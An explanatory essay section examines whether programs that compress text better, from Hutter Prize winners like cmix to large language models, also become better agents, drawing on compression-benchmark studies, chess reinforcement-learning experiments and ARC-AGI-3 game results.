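In the control experiments, the models predicted the same environments in which the agents had to act. The Hutter Prize pays for predicting an encyclopedia, which is further removed from action. The argument for the prize therefore needs evidence that programs which predict human text better also become better at achieving goals. Some of that evidence could come from the prize's winning programs, or from large language models, which developers train to minimise the same code length without the prize's limits.

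### What the winning programs do

Since 2023 every award has gone to a version of cmix, a compressor by Byron Knoll. The Hutter Prize's table lists them as fast cmix, fx-cmix and fx2-cmix. The program predicts the file one bit at a time. Many small predictors each give a probability that the next bit is a 1. One might look only at the last three characters, another at the current word and the word before it. A mixer combines their answers:

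p = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ · ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))),

where pᵢ is the probability from predictor i, wᵢ is its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum back into a probability. A predictor that gives 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one that is nearly certain adds a lot. Suppose one predictor gives 0.9 and has a weight of 0.8, and another gives 0.6 and has a weight of 0.4. The sum is then 1.92, and p is 0.87.

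Once the mixer sees the true bit y, it changes each weight by

η · (y − p) · ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where η is a small number such as 0.02. If the bit is a 1, the first weight rises from 0.8 to 0.806 and the second from 0.4 to 0.401. If it is a 0, they fall to 0.762 and 0.393, so the more confident predictor loses more for being wrong. Each change moves the weights in the direction that would have shortened the code for that bit. Fraser compares the whole arrangement to a simple neural network, and considers this constant adjustment necessary for winning.

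Other changes have less to do with learning. Fraser lists tricks that entrants use, such as tuning how the program uses memory and removing code for compressing images. Removing that code lowers the total for enwik9 but makes the program less general. Fraser also doubts that a deep grasp of meaning helps in the contest, since the code for it may take up more bytes than it saves, and thinks that recent entries probably overfit enwik9. The Hutter Prize's answers are more hopeful, predicting that most progress will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, and that such programs will compress other texts well too.

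None of these programs chooses actions. Veness and colleagues built an agent on a compressor, but it used context tree weighting, a method from the 1990s, before the prize began. The writer Gwern argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that 20 years of prize records have had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. Gwern thinks the contest's most lasting contribution may be that enwik8 and enwik9 became convenient test files for other researchers.

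### The price of a large model

Gwern blames the rule that counts the program's size. It prevents cheating, but it also excludes the large models that have advanced AI. Suppose a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits (0.00125 bytes) on every byte of text. It must compress about 800 TB of text, or 800,000 files the size of enwik9, to save as much space as it adds. On enwik9 itself, it would save only 1.25 MB. The next winner has to beat the record by about 1.1 MB, so an entrant with this improvement could add at most 140 KB to the program and still win.

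Large networks do better under looser rules. Gwern gives the example of Fabrice Bellard's nncp, a 56-million-parameter network that beat cmix on enwik9 in 2021 using a single graphics processor.

The reply in the Hutter Prize's answers is that a network can start nearly empty and learn from the file as it goes, as Tommy He's did. Hutter grants that large networks trained this way have produced the smallest compressed files, but they are too slow for the contest's limit on computing power. He defends that limit separately, arguing that an advance in algorithms should show up in 100 hours of computing as well as in 10,000. Allowing graphics processors would also favour methods that do the same operation on many numbers at once, and so discourage other ideas. Sparse networks, in which most connections are missing, had this disadvantage until hardware began to support them.

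Theory doesn't determine where to set the limit. Under one standard proposal, a program's penalty grows by one bit each time its running time doubles. The penalty for a program that takes 30 days would then be only 21 bits (less than three bytes) larger than for one that takes a second.

Some evidence supports Hutter's emphasis on ideas. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold. Most of this comes from many small improvements that add up, much as the prize's records do. But the estimates cover image classifiers and language models, not programs like cmix.

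The reply also doesn't answer part of Gwern's objection. A network that starts untrained can learn only from one gigabyte of text, and if it has been trained on other text beforehand, its weights count towards the total size. Hutter counts the weights because a network trained on the whole internet may already have been trained on the test text. Gwern would prevent that by testing programs on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants could train their programs on anything, and the programs would then have to predict the next month's edits to Wikipedia with a fixed amount of computing power. The programs would also be given the current champion's predictions and would score only for the bits they save beyond those.

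Hutter hopes that a winning algorithm, given a thousand times the resources, would excel at some AI task. Running a winning algorithm with those resources would test the prize's premise directly. No one has done this yet, so the best evidence comes from models that would fail under the prize's rules.

### Fewer bits, higher scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Hutter's claim on 31 public language models from many organisations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent text that was unlikely to be in its training data, then compared this with the model's average score on 12 benchmarks in three areas.

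| Area | Text they compressed | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code from GitHub | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math |

The correlation between bits per character and the average score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 in each area. A straight line predicted a model's overall average to within about 3 percentage points. Models with unusual designs fell on the same line. Three models from the Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than the line predicted. Huang and colleagues left them out of that calculation because the models had apparently seen some of the questions in training.

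Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation between compression and test scores when the text didn't match the test, as when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. A smaller mismatch also weakened the correlation. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, it was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. If good compression were only a sign of a large and well-trained model, we would expect the choice of text to matter less. But these comparisons are between finished models, so they can't show that every way of saving bits, such as removing the image code from a compressor, raises scores.

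*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* also ignores the length of the model, which the prize counts along with the compressed text. Huang and colleagues count only the bits for the text, log₂(1/P), and argue that the model's size becomes negligible if it compresses enough text. One of their models, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so under the prize's rules its archive of a one-gigabyte file would be over 140 GB. The link between compression and ability is therefore strongest where the prize's rule on size doesn't apply.

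*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) later found a different curve for code. It tested code models in several programming languages and found a logarithmic relationship between their scores and bits per character. On such a curve, halving the bits per character raises the score by the same amount whether a model starts at 0.8 or 0.4. Better compression still goes with better code, but the same reduction in bits raises the score more for a model that already compresses well.

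None of the 12 benchmarks requires a model to take a series of actions. The knowledge questions mostly ask for facts or for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The coding and mathematics problems require more reasoning, but the model still only answers one short prompt. It never sees the result of one action before choosing the next, and it doesn't have to explore.

### Adding reward

Developers usually train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how the first stage affects the last. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. This training reduces the code length of the games but doesn't reward the model for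 winning.

They then fine-tuned the models on examples that list several ways a game could continue before choosing one. Finally, they trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The model picks a move, receives the opponent's reply and picks the next move. It gets a reward of 1 if all its moves are correct and 0 otherwise.

Models that compressed unseen human games into shorter codes solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Code length predicted puzzle results less well before reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

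This result supports Hutter more directly than the benchmark scores do. The models learned to predict what people did, and this made them better at choosing their own moves. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern in mathematics. Shen and colleagues saved it at 14 points in its training, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of mostly mathematical text. At about four bytes per token, even the earliest version was trained on roughly 40 times as much text as enwik9 contains.

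In both cases, though, the text came from the same field as the task. Chess games are nearly ideal preparation for chess puzzles. Wikipedia describes chess and thousands of other activities, but it rarely records them step by step.

Reinforcement learning also made its own contribution. With a small budget, the 20-million-parameter model did best when 5 percent of the computing power went to reinforcement learning, and with the largest budget the best share was 32 percent. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. After this training, the models considered more alternatives at each point but didn't look further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

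Prediction helps here partly because it solves an exploration problem. A model can't learn from a reward it never receives. If it finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts will include a success only 6 percent of the time. If better pretraining raises that rate to one in 20, they will include a success 96 percent of the time. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early versions of a language model and found that the more often a version could solve a problem in at least one of several attempts, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning.

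Good scores before reinforcement learning don't guarantee good results after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating the same fine-tuning examples more often could raise a model's score before reinforcement learning but make its results afterward worse. In the Qwen3 family of models, fine-tuning on more examples improved the earlier scores substantially but didn't change the final results.

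Code length can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reviews studies in which models with similar pretraining loss differed substantially after fine-tuning, and one in which longer pretraining made the results after fine-tuning worse. It also cites a study of robots trained by imitation, in which the version with the lowest prediction loss could perform much worse than another version. The models in Shen's experiments shared a design and a source of data, and the relationship may be less reliable when those differ.

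### Thinking longer at run time

A trained model can also improve without learning to predict text any better, if it reasons at length before it answers. The clearest early case was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models improved on many other tests as they grew but still did poorly on this one. Scores rose when models began to reason at run time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent with limited computing power and 88 percent without the limit.

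In Hutter's scheme this extra work belongs mostly to planning, though the model does it by predicting one word at a time. It also depends on what the model already knows. The foundation argues that reasoning models work well where training can check their answers exactly and where their pretraining covers the subject, because without that coverage they have too little to reason with.

### A game without instructions

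ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's latest test, comes much closer to testing an agent as Hutter defines it. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and then sees how the grid changes. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The foundation names four abilities that the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning. These match the four possible sources of the difficulty of intelligence, and a compressor does only the modelling.

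The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't look up the answer in memorised text. They are also hard to win by luck, because the foundation checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the first. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers it.

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but frontier models scored below 1 percent in March 2026. On an earlier preview, systematic exploration helped more than skill at predicting text. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program, much simpler than a language model, that keeps a map of the states it has visited and uses the look of the screen to decide what to try first. It clearly outperformed the best language models of the time.

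Within months the scores rose sharply, partly because of changes to the models' memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the history when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

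The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they are available to all users and testers report them. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for that model, which OpenAI released in September.

| Model | Games | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
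|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each row compares the same model in both setups. Its weights don't change, so its code length for a fixed text doesn't either, but its score as an agent can rise by 80 points. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra also scored higher when it reasoned longer, going from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. When it could keep its reasoning, the amount of effort hardly mattered.

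This shows how much an agent's success can depend on something that the size of a compressed file doesn't measure. It doesn't count against Hutter's theory, because AIXI always predicts from its complete history, while the standard setup removes part of the model's history.

Memory doesn't explain the whole increase. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games in July, far below GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the new model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions. For November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. It gives one score per model without naming the setup, so it doesn't show the cause either.

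Scores on single-answer tests don't explain the increase. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both from July, at 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, GPT-5.6 was two points ahead. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent and Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. Some of that gap may be because GPT-5.6 lost its reasoning in the standard setup, but nobody could have predicted the gap from scores on the older puzzles.

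GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, recorded where the objects were, and listed the moves it planned to make. In another setup, it could run code and wrote programs that modelled the game and searched for good moves. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat and the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw. At maximum effort, in the setup that keeps its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

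So the model accurately predicts its environment, as Hutter's argument requires. It plans with these predictions and seeks out the observations it needs to make them. Its training on text may have prepared it for this, but enwik9 contains no instructions for these games, and the model had to work out their rules while playing.

The games are still a narrow test of action. Each has deterministic rules and a fixed goal that the player has to discover rather than choose, and the screen shows when the player reaches a new level. ARC Prize therefore doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

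Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of prediction, because developers change many things at once. Code length is also hard to compare after fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text well. Huang and colleagues therefore tested only pretrained models that hadn't been fine-tuned. Shen's method would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train several models on different amounts of general text, give them all the same reinforcement learning and memory, and see whether the best compressors also became the best players.
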